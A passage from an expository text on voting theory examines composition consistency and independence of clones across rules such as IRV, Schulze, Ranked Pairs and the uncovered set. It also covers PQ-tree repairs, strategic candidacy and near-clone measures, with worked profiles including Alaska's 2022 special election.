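We assumed above that the name of a set makes no difference. Laffond and colleagues defined the axiom only for neutral rules. Brandl and colleagues form the summary by keeping one member of each clone set under its own name, and prove that neutrality then follows. To see why, take any profile that contains a, and insert a new alternative x next to a on every ballot. We can summarise {a, x} by keeping either a or x. Both summaries must give the same answer on whether the set wins and which outsiders win, so it cannot matter whether the alternative is called a or x. A few such replacements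 can swap any two names.

A rule can satisfy composition consistency, like population consistency, by declaring many ties. The Pareto rule is one example. If an outsider dominates one clone, it dominates all of them and so eliminates the whole set in the summary. If one clone dominates another, it also does so in the restriction. The Pareto rule is population consistent too, so the two axioms conflict only if we also want the rule to be decisive.

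### Instant-runoff voting can elect the wrong clone

In the twelve-voter election, IRV elects A in the summary and a₂ in the restriction, where a₂ wins by 9 votes to 3. But IRV elects a₁ when all four alternatives are on the ballot, so it is not composition consistent.

This happens because IRV eliminates a₂ in the first round, when the ballots of seven of the nine voters who prefer a₂ to a₁ still count for b or c. Only the five voters who rank a clone first affect which clone survives, and they prefer a₁ by three to two.

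An alternative outside the clone set can also affect which clone wins. If c withdraws, its three ballots go to a₂, which then has five first places, against four for b and three for a₁. IRV now eliminates a₁, and a₂ beats b eight to four. Alternative c loses when it stands, but its presence changes the winner from a₂ to a₁. This is compatible with independence of clones, because c is not a clone of any other alternative.

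### Schulze's rule and Split Cycle can elect too many clones

Schulze's rule and Split Cycle both choose a₂ in the twelve-voter election. Berker and colleagues use a different profile, with 15 voters, to show that these rules also violate composition consistency:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | bcad |
| 5 | dcba |
| 2 | adbc |
| 2 | adcb |

The alternatives b and c are clones. The pairwise comparisons are as follows:

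| Victory | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| b over a, and c over a | 11–4 | 7 |
| a over d | 10–5 | 5 |
| d over b, and d over c | 9–6 | 3 |
| b over c | 8–7 | 1 |

In the summary, the clone set beats a, a beats d, and d beats the clone set. The last victory is the weakest, so both rules override it and elect the clone set. In the restriction, b beats c by 8 to 7, so both rules elect b. A composition-consistent rule with these results must elect b alone in the full profile, but both rules elect b and c.

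Under Schulze's rule, the chain from c through a and d to b has strength 3, and so does the chain from b through a and d to c. The direct victory of b over c has strength only 1, so neither clone has a stronger chain than the other. Split Cycle produces the same tie because it discards b's victory over c, the weakest in the cycle b, c, a, d. If d, which loses, withdraws, then b beats both remaining alternatives and wins alone under both rules.

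These failures are milder than IRV's. All the clones have the same margins against every outsider, so a chain that leaves the clone set from one member can leave it equally well from any other, and it can return to any member. Chains through outsiders therefore connect every pair of clones with the same strength in both directions, so they can cancel a victory between clones but never reverse one. When a clone set wins, both rules elect every clone that composition consistency would select, and sometimes others too.

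The extra winners still matter because somebody has to break the tie. If the 15 voters toss a coin between b and c, they elect c half the time, although a majority prefers b to c and the two do equally well against every other candidate.

### Ranked Pairs and the problem of equal margins

Ranked Pairs handles both profiles correctly. With the 15 voters, it locks in b and c over a, then a over d. It skips d's victories over b and c because they would complete cycles, and finally locks in b over c, so b wins alone. Under Schulze's rule, a chain from c to b prevented this, but Ranked Pairs skips the last step of that chain, d's victory over b.

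Difficulties arise only when margins are equal or a pair is tied. Tideman's original version elects every alternative that wins under at least one order of processing equal margins. According to Holliday and Pacuit's *Split Cycle* (2020), Tideman proved that this version is independent of clones if no pair is tied and the only equal margins are those that clones force, such as a₁ and a₂ having the same margin over b. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, showed that it can violate independence of clones otherwise.

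Their counterexample has nine voters and seven candidates, of whom b and b′ are clones. Ten victories have the same score, 6 votes to 3:

- a, b, b′ and c each beat d.
- d beats e.
- e beats b and b′.
- b and b′ beat f.
- f beats a.

All other victories are 5 to 4, including a over b, b over c, and c over a. For a to win, the rule must skip f's victory over a, so it must already have locked a chain from a down to f. The only possible chain goes from a to d to e, then to b or b′, and then to f.

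If b′ is not running, this chain must pass through b. Since c beats d, the final ranking then places c above d, e and b, so the rule can no longer lock b over c. Nothing prevents it from locking c over a, and a loses under every order.

If b′ is also a candidate, the chain can run through b′ instead. The rule can lock b over d early, which keeps b above d and e, while b′ ranks below them. It can then lock a over b and b over c, which together block c's victory over a, so a wins. Adding a clone of b therefore turns a from a certain loser into a possible winner. This works only because d and e end up between the two clones in the final ranking.

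Zavist and Tideman's solution is to break all ties with the ballot of one designated voter. If a pair is tied, this voter's preference counts as the majority preference. If two pairs have equal margins, the rule first processes the pair whose higher-placed member ranks higher on the voter's ballot. If both pairs have the same higher-placed member, the rule compares their lower-placed members in the same way. For the ballot abc, the order is ab, ac, bc.

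This method never places an outsider between two clones. Zavist and Tideman prove this by considering the earliest decisions that could separate two clones, with one clone above an outsider and the other below it. Both clones have the same margin against the outsider, so a majority cannot prefer one clone to the outsider and the outsider to the other clone. Both comparisons must therefore be exact ties. The designated voter's ballot breaks these ties, and it ranks the clones next to each other, so it cannot put the outsider between them.

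Zavist and Tideman concluded that the modified rule is independent of clones. Berker and colleagues proved that it is also composition consistent. The rule skips a victory between two clones only if it has already locked a chain in the opposite direction. Every candidate on such a chain falls between the two clones in the final ranking, so it must also be a clone. The rule therefore orders the clones as it would if no one else were running.

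However, the rule is no longer anonymous, since it does not treat all voters equally. Tideman suggested to Holliday and Pacuit that anonymity could be restored by running the rule once with each voter as the tie-breaker and electing everyone who wins at least once. This version is still independent of clones, but Berker and colleagues showed that it is not composition consistent.

An example with two voters, whose ballots are a₁a₂b and ba₂a₁, shows why. Every pair is tied, so the rule follows the tie-breaker's ballot. It elects a₁ if the first voter breaks ties and b if the second does, so the final winners are a₁ and b. Composition consistency requires a₂ to win as well, because the clone set ties with b in the summary and the two clones tie with each other in the restriction. Alternative a₂ loses because the only voter who prefers it to a₁ would elect b as tie-breaker. Selecting the tie-breaking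 voter at random violates the corresponding axiom for lotteries.

| How Ranked Pairs breaks ties | Anonymous | Independent of clones | Composition consistent | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible order, electing all resulting winners | Yes | No | No | No, NP-hard |
| The ballot of one fixed voter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each voter's ballot in turn, electing all resulting winners | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

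The differences between these versions matter mainly in small electorates, such as a committee of nine. If no pair is tied and the only equal margins are those that clones force, all three versions elect the same alternative, the one composition consistency requires. Other equal margins are uncommon in an election with thousands of voters, and they affect the winner only if they occur in a cycle.

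### Rules that use only the majority relation

Some rules depend only on who beats whom, not on the margins. If no pair is tied, theorists call the list of wins and losses a tournament, and such a rule a tournament solution. The axiom for tournaments applies to components, which include many sets that are not clone sets. The difference is unimportant for these rules, because any tournament with a component can also come from a profile in which every voter ranks the component's members together. A rule that depends only on wins and losses must choose the same winners in both cases.

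The top cycle, also known as the Smith set, is the smallest non-empty set of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it. An alternative belongs to the top cycle if a chain of victories leads from it to every other alternative. In the twelve-voter election, a₁ beats b, b beats c, and c beats a₂, so a chain leads from a₁ to each of the other three. The top cycle therefore contains all four alternatives. Composition consistency would exclude a₁ because it loses to a₂ in the restriction to the clone set. As with Schulze's rule, the failure comes from a chain that leaves the clone set and returns to it.

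Alternative-Smith alternates between discarding every alternative outside the top cycle and, like IRV, eliminating the alternative with the fewest first places. In this election the top cycle contains every alternative, so the rule proceeds like IRV and elects a₁. Berker and colleagues conclude that it is not composition consistent either.

The uncovered set does better, selecting {a₂, b, c} as composition consistency requires. An alternative x covers y if x beats y and every alternative that y beats. Here a₂ covers a₁ because it beats both a₁ and b, the only alternative that a₁ beats. In any clone set, two clones have the same results against outsiders, so whether one covers the other depends only on results inside the set. If an outsider covers one clone, it covers them all.

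Pairwise ties complicate this, because definitions of covering that agree in every tournament can then give different results. Peter Fishburn's version does not explicitly require x to beat y. Under this definition, x covers y if everyone who beats x also beats y, and somebody beats y but not x. Suppose that six voters have these ballots:

- oabc, obca and ocab
- abco, bcao and cabo

Alternatives a, b and c are clones, and each ties with o by three votes to three. Each clone also loses to another clone by four to two, while no alternative beats o. Under Fishburn's definition, o therefore covers all three clones and wins alone. If only one clone were present, it would tie with o and both would win, so this version of the uncovered set violates even independence of clones. Requiring x to beat y in order to cover it avoids the problem, since o beats none of the clones. With that requirement,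 the uncovered set remains composition consistent when there are pairwise ties.

Elkind and colleagues report that Laffond and colleagues proved composition consistency for three other tournament solutions: the Banks set, the minimal covering set and the tournament equilibrium set. They also found that the Slater rule, which chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest majority victories, is not composition-consistent.

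However, the uncovered set can leave several candidates tied, and most elections need a single winner. Here it selects a₂, the better version of a, but leaves it tied with b and c, because each of the three beats one of the others and the rule ignores margins. Ranked Pairs uses the margins to break the cycle and elects a₂ alone.

### Why rankings create a conflict

Berker and colleagues extend the axiom to rules that return rankings. The outcome of such a rule must be exactly the rankings obtained by taking a winning ranking of the clone sets and replacing each set with a winning ranking of its members.

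They show that no anonymous rule can satisfy this condition. The proof needs only two voters with opposite ballots, abc and cba. Both {a, b} and {b, c} are clone sets here, and they overlap in b. The voters disagree whenever only two alternatives or sets are compared, so anonymity and neutrality require both orders to win.

If we group a with b, the pair can stand above or below c, and a can stand above or below b. The winning rankings must therefore be abc, bac, cab and cba. If we group b with c instead, they must be abc, acb, bca and cba. The two lists differ, so no outcome satisfies the axiom. Kemeny's rule matches neither list, because it returns all six rankings.

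This conflict does not arise for winner sets, because both groupings require a three-way tie. Ranked Pairs avoids the contradiction if a designated voter's ballot breaks ties, but the rule is then no longer anonymous. It returns that voter's ballot, which keeps a next to b and b next to c. The contradiction also requires an exact tie between the two voters. If a second abc voter joins, majority decisions lead to abc under either grouping.

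### Is the stronger condition worth having?

Zavist and Tideman based their case for independence of clones on a spatial picture of politics. If voters see two candidates in the same position, no voter will rank a third candidate between them. The number of candidates at each position should not affect which position wins. On this view, it does not matter which clone takes office, because the winning position is the same.

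But voters can care a great deal about the difference between clones. Two drafts of a constitution may agree on every major question and still differ in a badly worded clause. If nine of twelve members prefer the corrected draft and the rule adopts the other one, they can reasonably object that the rule ignored the most relevant information on their ballots. Clones can also differ widely. Zavist and Tideman themselves note that candidates in different positions can be clones simply because no voter ranked anyone between them, as with the communist and the fascist in the previous section.

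A supporter of IRV can reply that the five voters who ranked the two versions of a first should choose between them, much as party members choose a nominee in a closed primary. These five voters prefer a₁ by three to two, and a₂ leads overall only because of the seven voters who put b or c first. Composition consistency resembles an open primary in which opponents have the same say as supporters. The disagreement is about whether voters who rank the clones higher should have more influence over the choice between them.

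For an election to public office, the argument for counting everyone equally seems stronger. The winner will govern the b and c voters too, and once a's side has won, the choice between a₁ and a₂ is all that remains to be decided for them. IRV is also an unreliable way to leave the choice to a party's own supporters. When c withdraws, its three voters help choose between the clones and a₂ wins, even though the five original supporters cast the same ballots as before.

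This reply does not help Schulze's rule or Split Cycle, because neither gives a party's supporters extra weight. A better defence of them is that a majority of 8 to 7 is weak evidence when it belongs to a cycle of stronger majorities. In the 15-voter election, though, the other majorities in the cycle provide no evidence about whether b or c is better, since both clones have the same results against a and d. The only evidence on that question is the head-to-head comparison between the clones, which favours b.

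Composition consistency also preserves part of a stronger requirement, choice consistency across agendas, under which an alternative that wins from a long list must win from every shorter list that includes it. Zavist and Tideman describe independence of clones as a weakened form of this requirement. No practical rule can meet the full requirement, because majorities can form cycles. If a wins a three-way cycle and the alternative it beats withdraws, a loses to the one that remains. But composition consistency guarantees that a winner still wins if the list shrinks to its clone set.

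Composition consistency can also reduce computation, because one can solve the summary first and then examine only the winning sets. *On the Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Composition-Consistent Tournament Solutions* defines a number that reflects how far a tournament can be broken into components, and proves that the time needed to compute any composition-consistent tournament solution grows steeply only with this number. A tournament with many alternatives can therefore still be easy to solve if it consists of small parts.

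The main drawback is that few familiar rules satisfy the axiom. Of the clone-independent rules that Berker and colleagues examined, only Ranked Pairs with a fixed tie-breaking voter did. A committee could accept this if its chair already breaks ties, but it would be hard to give one citizen's ballot a special role in a public election. A public election could instead use the version of Ranked Pairs that consults every voter's ballot in turn, which might choose the wrong clones only when margins are equal. The alternative is to apply the definition directly, by running a familiar rule first on the clone sets and then within the winning set.

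## Making a rule composition consistent, and what candidates gain

Clone sets can overlap, which complicates running a rule first on the clone sets and then within the winning set. With the ballots abc and cba, for example, {a, b} and {b, c} are both clone sets. Berker and colleagues found a method that handles all the clone sets together and turns any neutral rule into a composition-consistent one.

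### Storing clone sets in a tree

The method uses a PQ-tree, a data structure that Kellogg Booth and George Lueker introduced in 1976. The leaves of the tree are the alternatives, and each branching node represents the clone set made up of all the leaves below it.

If two voters cast the ballots abcd and dcab, the clone sets are {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, apart from single alternatives and the full set. {a, b} lies inside {a, b, c}, while {c, d} and {a, b, c} overlap in c.

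To build the tree, we look for a smallest clone set that has at least two members and does not partly overlap any other. Here this is {a, b}, because {c, d} partly overlaps {a, b, c}. We join a and b under a node and treat them as a single alternative X, so the ballots become Xcd and dcX. The remaining clone sets {X, c} and {c, d} partly overlap, so we cannot group further, and X, c and d become the three children of the tree's root.

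In *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences* (2011), Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko showed that such a tree needs only two types of node:

- At a P-node, no group of two or more children forms a clone set, except all of them together.
- At a Q-node, every ballot ranks the children in one fixed order or its reverse, so any run of neighbouring children forms a clone set.

The root in the example is a Q-node. A node with two children fits both descriptions, so we can call it either type. The tree can be much shorter than a list of clone sets. If all voters rank twenty alternatives in the same order, one Q-node stores all 210 clone sets, counting single alternatives.

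### Running a rule down the tree

The algorithm starts at the root and works downwards.

1. At a P-node, it runs the rule on the children, treating each child as one alternative, and continues with every child that wins.
2. At a Q-node, it puts the children in whichever of the two orders more voters use and runs the rule on the first two only. If the first wins, it continues with the first child. If the second wins, it continues with the last child. If they tie, it continues with all the children.
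3. Any single alternative that it reaches is a winner.

Two children are enough at a Q-node because the same voters prefer the earlier child in every pair, so a neutral rule must decide every pair the same way. If the first child defeats the second, it also defeats all the others. If the later child wins each pair, the last child defeats all the others. The second case can happen only under a rule that sometimes elects the less popular of two alternatives.

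Running the rule on all the children of a Q-node could give the wrong result. Suppose two voters rank abc and one ranks cba. Anti-plurality elects b, whom nobody ranks last. But b and c are clones, and a beats that pair by two votes to one, so composition consistency requires a to win. The algorithm instead compares only a with b and elects a.

In the twelve-voter election with two versions of a, the root is a P-node with children {a₁, a₂}, b and c. IRV elects the clone set, so the algorithm moves down to that set, where a₂ beats a₁ by 9 to 3. The repaired rule therefore elects a₂ instead of a₁. The same repair makes Schulze's rule elect b alone in the 15-voter election, because b and c are now compared separately, and b wins by 8 to 7.

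### What the repair keeps and what it loses

Berker and colleagues proved that the repair preserves anonymity. If the original rule always elects the Condorcet winner, so does the repaired rule. This is because the margin between two clone sets equals the margin between any member of one and any member of the other, so the branch that contains the Condorcet winner beats every other branch at each node. The repaired rule produces a tie only if the original rule ties at one of the nodes, so a rule that always elects a single winner continues to do so. If a rule is already composition consistent, the repair leaves it unchanged.

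The repair adds little computation. Building the tree for n voters and m alternatives takes O(nm³) steps, and the algorithm then runs the rule fewer than m times. If the original rule runs in polynomial time, so does the repaired one. A slow rule can even become faster, since it never runs on more alternatives at once than the largest P-node has children.

Laffond and colleagues had earlier defined another repair, the smallest composition-consistent rule that always includes the original winners. A serious drawback is that it can add winners but never remove any. Since IRV elects a₁ in the twelve-voter election, the repaired IRV must also elect a₁ when the two clones run alone, although most voters prefer a₂.

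However, the tree method can destroy monotonicity, the property that moving a winner up on some ballots never makes it lose. It can also destroy participation. Berker and colleagues show both with plurality and the following eleven voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a₁ a₂ a₃ b |
| 4 | a₃ a₁ a₂ b |
| 2 | a₂ a₃ a₁ b |
| 3 | b a₁ a₂ a₃ |

The alternatives a₁, a₂ and a₃ form a clone set, which beats b by 8 to 3. Within the set, a₁ has five first places, a₃ has four and a₂ has two, so repaired plurality elects a₁. If one of the last three voters moves a₁ to the top and submits a₁ba₂a₃, b now sits between the clones on that ballot, so no clone sets remain and the rule becomes ordinary plurality. Alternative a₃ then wins with four first places to a₁'s three, so a₁ loses because a voter ranked it higher.

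If a twelfth voter joins with the ballot a₁ba₂a₃ instead, a₃ wins for the same reason. This voter ranks a₃ last and would have got a₁ by staying at home, so the modified rule violates participation. It also violates population consistency, because the original eleven voters elect a₁, as would the new voter alone, but together they elect a₃. Ordinary plurality satisfies monotonicity, participation and population consistency, so making it composition consistent loses all three properties.

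Making a rule composition consistent preserves only weaker versions of monotonicity and participation, which apply to changes that leave every clone set intact. Berker and colleagues justify this restriction by assuming that clone sets reflect the candidates' real positions, which a realistic change in the ballots would not alter. That assumption is hard to accept because a single ballot among thousands can separate two clones.

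A voter can separate the clones on purpose. If one of the four a₃ supporters submits a₃ba₁a₂, the clone set disappears and a₃ wins. Under ordinary plurality, voters cannot help their favourite by reordering the candidates below it.

A candidate with no chance of winning can also undo the repair. Suppose z joins the 15-voter election, and two voters rank it between b and c while the other 13 rank it last. Then z loses every pairwise comparison by at least 13 to 2, but b and c are no longer clones, and the repaired version of Schulze's rule again elects both.

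When a profile has no clones, the repaired rule is the same as the original. Since clone sets are unlikely in political elections, the repair would seldom change the winner. Berker and colleagues expect it to matter more when the voters or alternatives are not people. A search engine may combine results from several ranking algorithms, each of which is likely to list copies of a web page together. If benchmarks act as voters ranking AI models, variants of one model will probably get similar results on each benchmark. Both cases may have only a few voters, which makes it more likely that all of them rank the copies or variants next to each other.

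### Candidates who decide whether to run

Candidates can also change the list of alternatives by withdrawing. Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules*, mention two cases from the 2017 French presidential election. François Bayrou withdrew to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round, and Macron did. Yannick Jadot withdrew to help Benoît Hamon, who failed to qualify.

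Berker and colleagues analyse such decisions as a game in which each candidate either runs or drops out, and the voters' rankings are fixed. The distance between two candidates is the size of the smallest clone set that contains both, minus one. In the twelve-voter election, a₁ is at distance 1 from a₂ and at distance 3 from b and c. Each candidate wants the winner to be as close to them as possible, so they most prefer to win themselves. The worst outcome for every candidate is that nobody runs. For simplicity, Berker and colleagues assume that the rule always elects a single winner.

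Under plurality, a₂ has a reason to drop out, because this makes a₁ win instead of b.

If the rule is independent of clones, no candidate has such a reason. Take a candidate x and hold the other candidates' decisions fixed. Suppose y wins if x stays out, and another candidate z wins if x runs. Let K be the smallest clone set that contains both x and y. The winner is in K when x stays out, and adding x, which is also in K, cannot change whether K contains the winner, so z is in K. Every member of K is at least as close to x as y is, so x is no worse off with z as the winner.

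If x wins by running, x is better off. Running is therefore a dominant strategy, which means it is at least as good as dropping out, whatever the other candidates do.

Even so, the major American parties still hold primaries to choose a single nominee for elections that use IRV, which is independent of clones. Berker and colleagues suggest that candidates may not believe that running is harmless, or may fear that voters will blame them for a defeat. A more ordinary explanation is that a party with a fixed campaign budget can spend more on one candidate than on each of three.

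### When running is obviously safe

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, under which an action is "obviously dominant" if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any other action. A candidate can check this without working out the result of each combination of the others' decisions.

Running is not obviously dominant under ordinary IRV, where all candidates decide at the same time. In the twelve-voter election, the worst outcome for a₁ after running is that c wins, which happens if a₂ and c run but b does not. The best outcome after dropping out is that a₂ wins, which happens if everyone else runs. Without b in the race, c wins whether or not a₁ runs, but a₁ has to reason through the cases to see this. Otherwise, dropping out can look attractive because a₁ prefers a₂ to c.

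With the tree algorithm, the organiser can wait to ask candidates whether they are running until voters have ranked everybody who might run. The organiser starts at the root and asks b and c, the only single candidates there. If the set {a₁, a₂} loses, the organiser never needs to ask its members. If it wins, the organiser asks both, and one of them is elected unless both decline, in which case the count returns to the root without them.

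| For a₁ | Worst outcome of running | Best outcome of dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRV, all decide at once | c wins (distance 3) | a₂ wins (distance 1) |
| Repaired IRV, asked in the tree | a₂ wins (distance 1) | a₂ wins (distance 1) |

Running is now obviously dominant for a₁. Berker and colleagues prove the same for every candidate and every neutral rule that the organiser applies in this way. When the algorithm reaches a P-node and the organiser asks a candidate directly below it whether to run, that node is the smallest clone set containing the candidate and anyone else. Its other members are all equally close to the candidate. The worst outcome of running is that one of them wins, which is also the best outcome of dropping out. At a Q-node, the organiser asks a candidate only when that candidate is next in line to win, so a candidate who runs will win.

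This also reduces how much candidates must trust the organiser. A candidate who is asked at a P-node needs only the promise that, if they run, the winner will come from their smallest clone set. They can check this promise against the result.

Few public elections could wait until the votes are in to ask candidates whether they are running. A more practical version would list parties on the ballot and let all voters choose among the winning party's candidates afterwards. If the parties are clone sets, composition consistency guarantees the same result as a single election with every candidate.

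### What candidates want

All of this depends on candidates preferring winners who are close to them in the clone structure. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) allowed candidates to have any preferences. They call a rule candidate stable if no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing from the full field. They showed that, with three or more candidates, a candidate-stable rule that elects any candidate whom all voters rank first must be a dictatorship, where the same voter's favourite always wins. A 1998 draft of the paper shows that even if all candidates like themselves best, only a dictatorship ensures that no candidate ever gains by withdrawing from the full field, provided the candidates do not vote.

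Under a rule that follows the majority when only two candidates run, the winner in the cycle abc, bca, cab loses if the candidate they beat head-to-head withdraws. If b wins, for example, c can make a win by leaving, and c gains from this if c prefers a to b. Berker and colleagues avoid this problem because the cycle has no clones, so a and b are at the same distance from c and c is indifferent between them.

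This indifference is the weakest part of their model. If everyone runs in the twelve-voter election, one of the two versions of a wins under both ordinary and repaired IRV. If b drops out, c beats each version of a by 7 to 5. All four voters who rank b first rank c second. If b also prefers c to both versions of a, b should withdraw, even if the rule is composition consistent.

The assumption that clones are allies can also be false, as with the communist and the fascist whom every voter ranks below two moderates. According to the model, the communist would rather see the fascist win than a moderate. This mistake matters little because, as long as the fascist is running, independence of clones prevents the communist's entry from changing whether a moderate wins, or which one. The entry can only change the winner from the fascist to the communist. The assumption matters more when three or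 more enemies are clones, because one of them can then enter and change which of the others wins.

When candidates can have any preferences about one another, a rule's independence of clones does not reliably predict whether the field will be stable. Lang and colleagues ask whether there is always a set of running candidates that no candidate wants to leave or join and that produces the same winner as the full field. IRV, which is independent of clones, does not guarantee such a set when there are four or more candidates. Copeland's rule does whenever the number of voters is odd, although it is not independent of clones.

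## Alternatives that are almost clones

Exact clones become rarer as the number of voters grows, because a single unusual ballot can separate two alternatives. In *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025) consider it too much to expect every voter to recognise similar candidates as clones.

Even the closest pairs of alternatives can fall far short of being clones. In *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024) examined rankings of the French presidential candidates from a 2017 experiment in Grenoble. The two candidates most often ranked next to each other were Nathalie Arthaud and Philippe Poutou, both of the far left, but only 46.7% of voters ranked them that way. Among 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi, the closest pair was egg and cucumber roll, the only two vegetarian kinds, which 38.5% ranked next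 to each other.

In Alaska's special House election of 2022, two Republicans who were almost clones, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against the Democrat Mary Peltola. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the number of ballots of each kind. Of the 132,339 voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates, 86% ranked the two Republicans next to each other. The other 19,137 placed Peltola between them, if we count a candidate left off the ballot as last, so the Republicans were not exact clones. Peltola won under IRV. If Palin had not run, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,888 votes to 79,446 on these ballots, including those that ranked only one candidate. Palin's candidacy therefore changed the winner, even though IRV is independent of clones.

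### Two measures of closeness

Delemazure uses two measures of how far a pair of alternatives is from being clones. The first, α, is the share of voters we must remove so that the remaining voters all rank the two next to each other. For Begich and Palin, α is 0.14 among the voters who ranked at least two candidates. The second, β, is the average number of swaps per voter needed to bring the two together, where each swap exchanges two neighbours on a ballot. A voter who places three other alternatives between the two adds three swaps to the total.

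With three alternatives the measures are equal, because at most one alternative can stand between two others. With more alternatives they can disagree about which pair is closer. Delemazure gives an example with ten voters and a hundred alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking | Alternatives between a₁ and a₂ | Alternatives between a₁ and a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a₂ a₁ a₃ … a₁₀₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | a₁ a₂ a₃ … a₁₀₀ | 0 | 1 |
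| 1 | a₁ a₃ a₁₀₀ … a₂ | 98 | 0 |
| | α | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | β | 9.8 | 0.4 |

Only one voter separates a₁ from a₂, so they are the closer pair by α. But this voter puts them at opposite ends of the ballot, so a₁ and a₃ are much closer by β. Faliszewski and colleagues use a third measure, the largest number of outsiders that any voter places between the two, which is 98 for the first pair and 1 for the second. All three measures are easy to compute for a pair, but finding a larger set of a given size within a given limit on the third measure is NP-hard.

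A low α does not always mean that the alternatives are similar. A ballot ranking m alternatives has m − 1 pairs of neighbours out of m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the average pair is adjacent on a share 2/m of the ballots, however people vote. For ten kinds of sushi this average is 20%, and the two vegetarian kinds are adjacent on almost twice that share. With only four alternatives the average is 50%, so some pair has an α of at most 0.5 even if everybody votes at random.

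### Why the strict requirement is impossible

The simplest way to extend independence of clones is to treat near-clones like clones. Removing either of the two must then not affect whether the pair contains a winner or which other alternatives win. Delemazure proved that no rule that follows the majority when only two alternatives are left can satisfy this requirement. This is true however small α or β must be for two alternatives to count as near-clones.

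The proof uses k voters with the ballot abc, k with cba and one with acb. Alternatives b and c are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so with k = 500 the pair is one ballot in 1,001 away from being clones. The majorities are a over b, a over c and c over b, each by a single vote. Whichever alternative the rule elects, the requirement fails:

- If a wins, b must win after a withdraws, because a and b are near-clones. But a majority prefers c to b.
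- If b wins, c must win after b withdraws, because b and c are clones. But a majority prefers a to c.
- If c wins, b must win after c withdraws, for the same reason. But a majority prefers a to b.

Exact independence of clones already rules out b and c, so a must win, as it does under every rule that elects the Condorcet winner. The contradiction comes from requiring b to win once a is removed. Electing c is hard to fault then, since most voters prefer c to b.

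This example depends on its one-vote majorities. A voter who ranks a and b together prefers both to c or neither, so the share of voters who prefer a to c differs from the share who prefer b to c by at most α. If α is 0.1 and a beats c with more than 60% of the vote, b beats c too. Suppose a rule always elects the Condorcet winner, and this winner beats every outsider by such a clear majority. If the winner withdraws, its near-clone then wins. So when there is a Condorcet winner, such a rule can violate the strict requirement only if one of these contests is close.

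### Requiring that one of the two can leave

Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the outcome. As before, the outcome counts as unchanged if the same outsiders win and the pair contains a winner after the removal exactly when it did before. This excludes cases where either near-clone would win without the other but both lose when both run.

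The weaker requirement still allows one candidate to spoil the other's chances. In Alaska, Begich would have won if Palin had withdrawn, but his own withdrawal would have changed nothing because IRV eliminated him first. The election therefore satisfies the weaker requirement, although Begich's supporters had good reason to complain about Palin's candidacy.

With four or more alternatives, IRV, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule all fail even this requirement, for every α and β above zero. Here is Delemazure's example for IRV with 405 voters, of whom only the last four separate a from b:

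| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | abcd |
| 100 | bacd |
| 100 | dabc |
| 101 | cdab |
| 2 | adbc |
| 2 | bdac |

IRV elects a when a and b both run, but elects d if either withdraws. With all four alternatives running, a and b have 102 first places each, c has 101 and d has 100. IRV eliminates d, then c, and both times the ballots pass to a, which beats b by 303 to 102. If a withdraws, the two adbc ballots pass to d instead of b. This gives d 102 votes, so c is eliminated first. Its 101 ballots pass to d, which beats b by 203 to 202. If b withdraws instead, the two bdac ballots pass to d in the same way, and d beats a by 203 to 202.

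A different profile defeats both Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule. With 1,026 voters, of whom 13 separate a from b, its majority margins are as follows:

| Victory | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over b | 1,006 |
| b over c | 12 |
| c over a | 8 |
| a over d | 4 |
| d over b | 2 |

Alternatives c and d are tied. Both rules elect a, because the chain from a through b to c is stronger than c's direct victory over a. If b withdraws, this chain disappears and c wins. If a withdraws, no alternative beats d, so d wins. Exact clones could not produce this result, because they have equal margins against c, so b could not beat c while a loses to it. Here the contests with c are so close that a few voters are enough to make b win and a lose. Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can satisfy the weaker requirement with four or more alternatives.

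The results are better with three alternatives. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule then always satisfy the weaker requirement, at least in profiles where the rule elects a single winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, a losing near-clone can be removed without changing the winner. Otherwise the majorities form a cycle. Suppose a and b are the near-clones, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If c wins, b can be removed, because c still beats a. If a or b wins, a can be removed, because b still beats c. This argument never uses the assumption that a and b are close, so the result shows little about how the rules treat similar candidates.

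Closeness does matter for IRV, which satisfies the weaker requirement with three alternatives if α is at most one third. If IRV eliminates one of the near-clones first, removing that candidate beforehand doesn't change the winner. Now suppose the outsider c is eliminated first. Ties aside, c then has less than a third of the first places. At most another third of the voters place c between a and b, and each of them ranks either a or b first. We remove the near-clone that fewer of these voters rank first. This adds at most a sixth of all votes to c's total, which stays below one half, so the remaining near-clone wins.

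The guarantee fails just above one third. Suppose that 62 voters rank three candidates, with 20 voting cab, 11 acb, 11 bca, 10 abc and 10 bac. Slightly more than a third, 22 voters, rank c between a and b. IRV eliminates c, which has 20 first places, and elects a. But if either a or b withdraws, c ties the other 31 to 31.

### The role of small majority cycles

The argument for three alternatives extends to longer lists if the top cycle has at most three members. Delemazure proved this for an odd number of voters and every rule that always elects a member of the top cycle and whose winner doesn't change when alternatives outside it are removed. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule both have these properties, so they satisfy the weaker requirement under these conditions. If one of the near-clones is outside the top cycle, removing it doesn't change the winner. If both are inside, the top cycle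 has only one other member, and the argument for three alternatives applies. In the example with 1,026 voters, by contrast, d beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and a beats d, so the top cycle contains all four alternatives.

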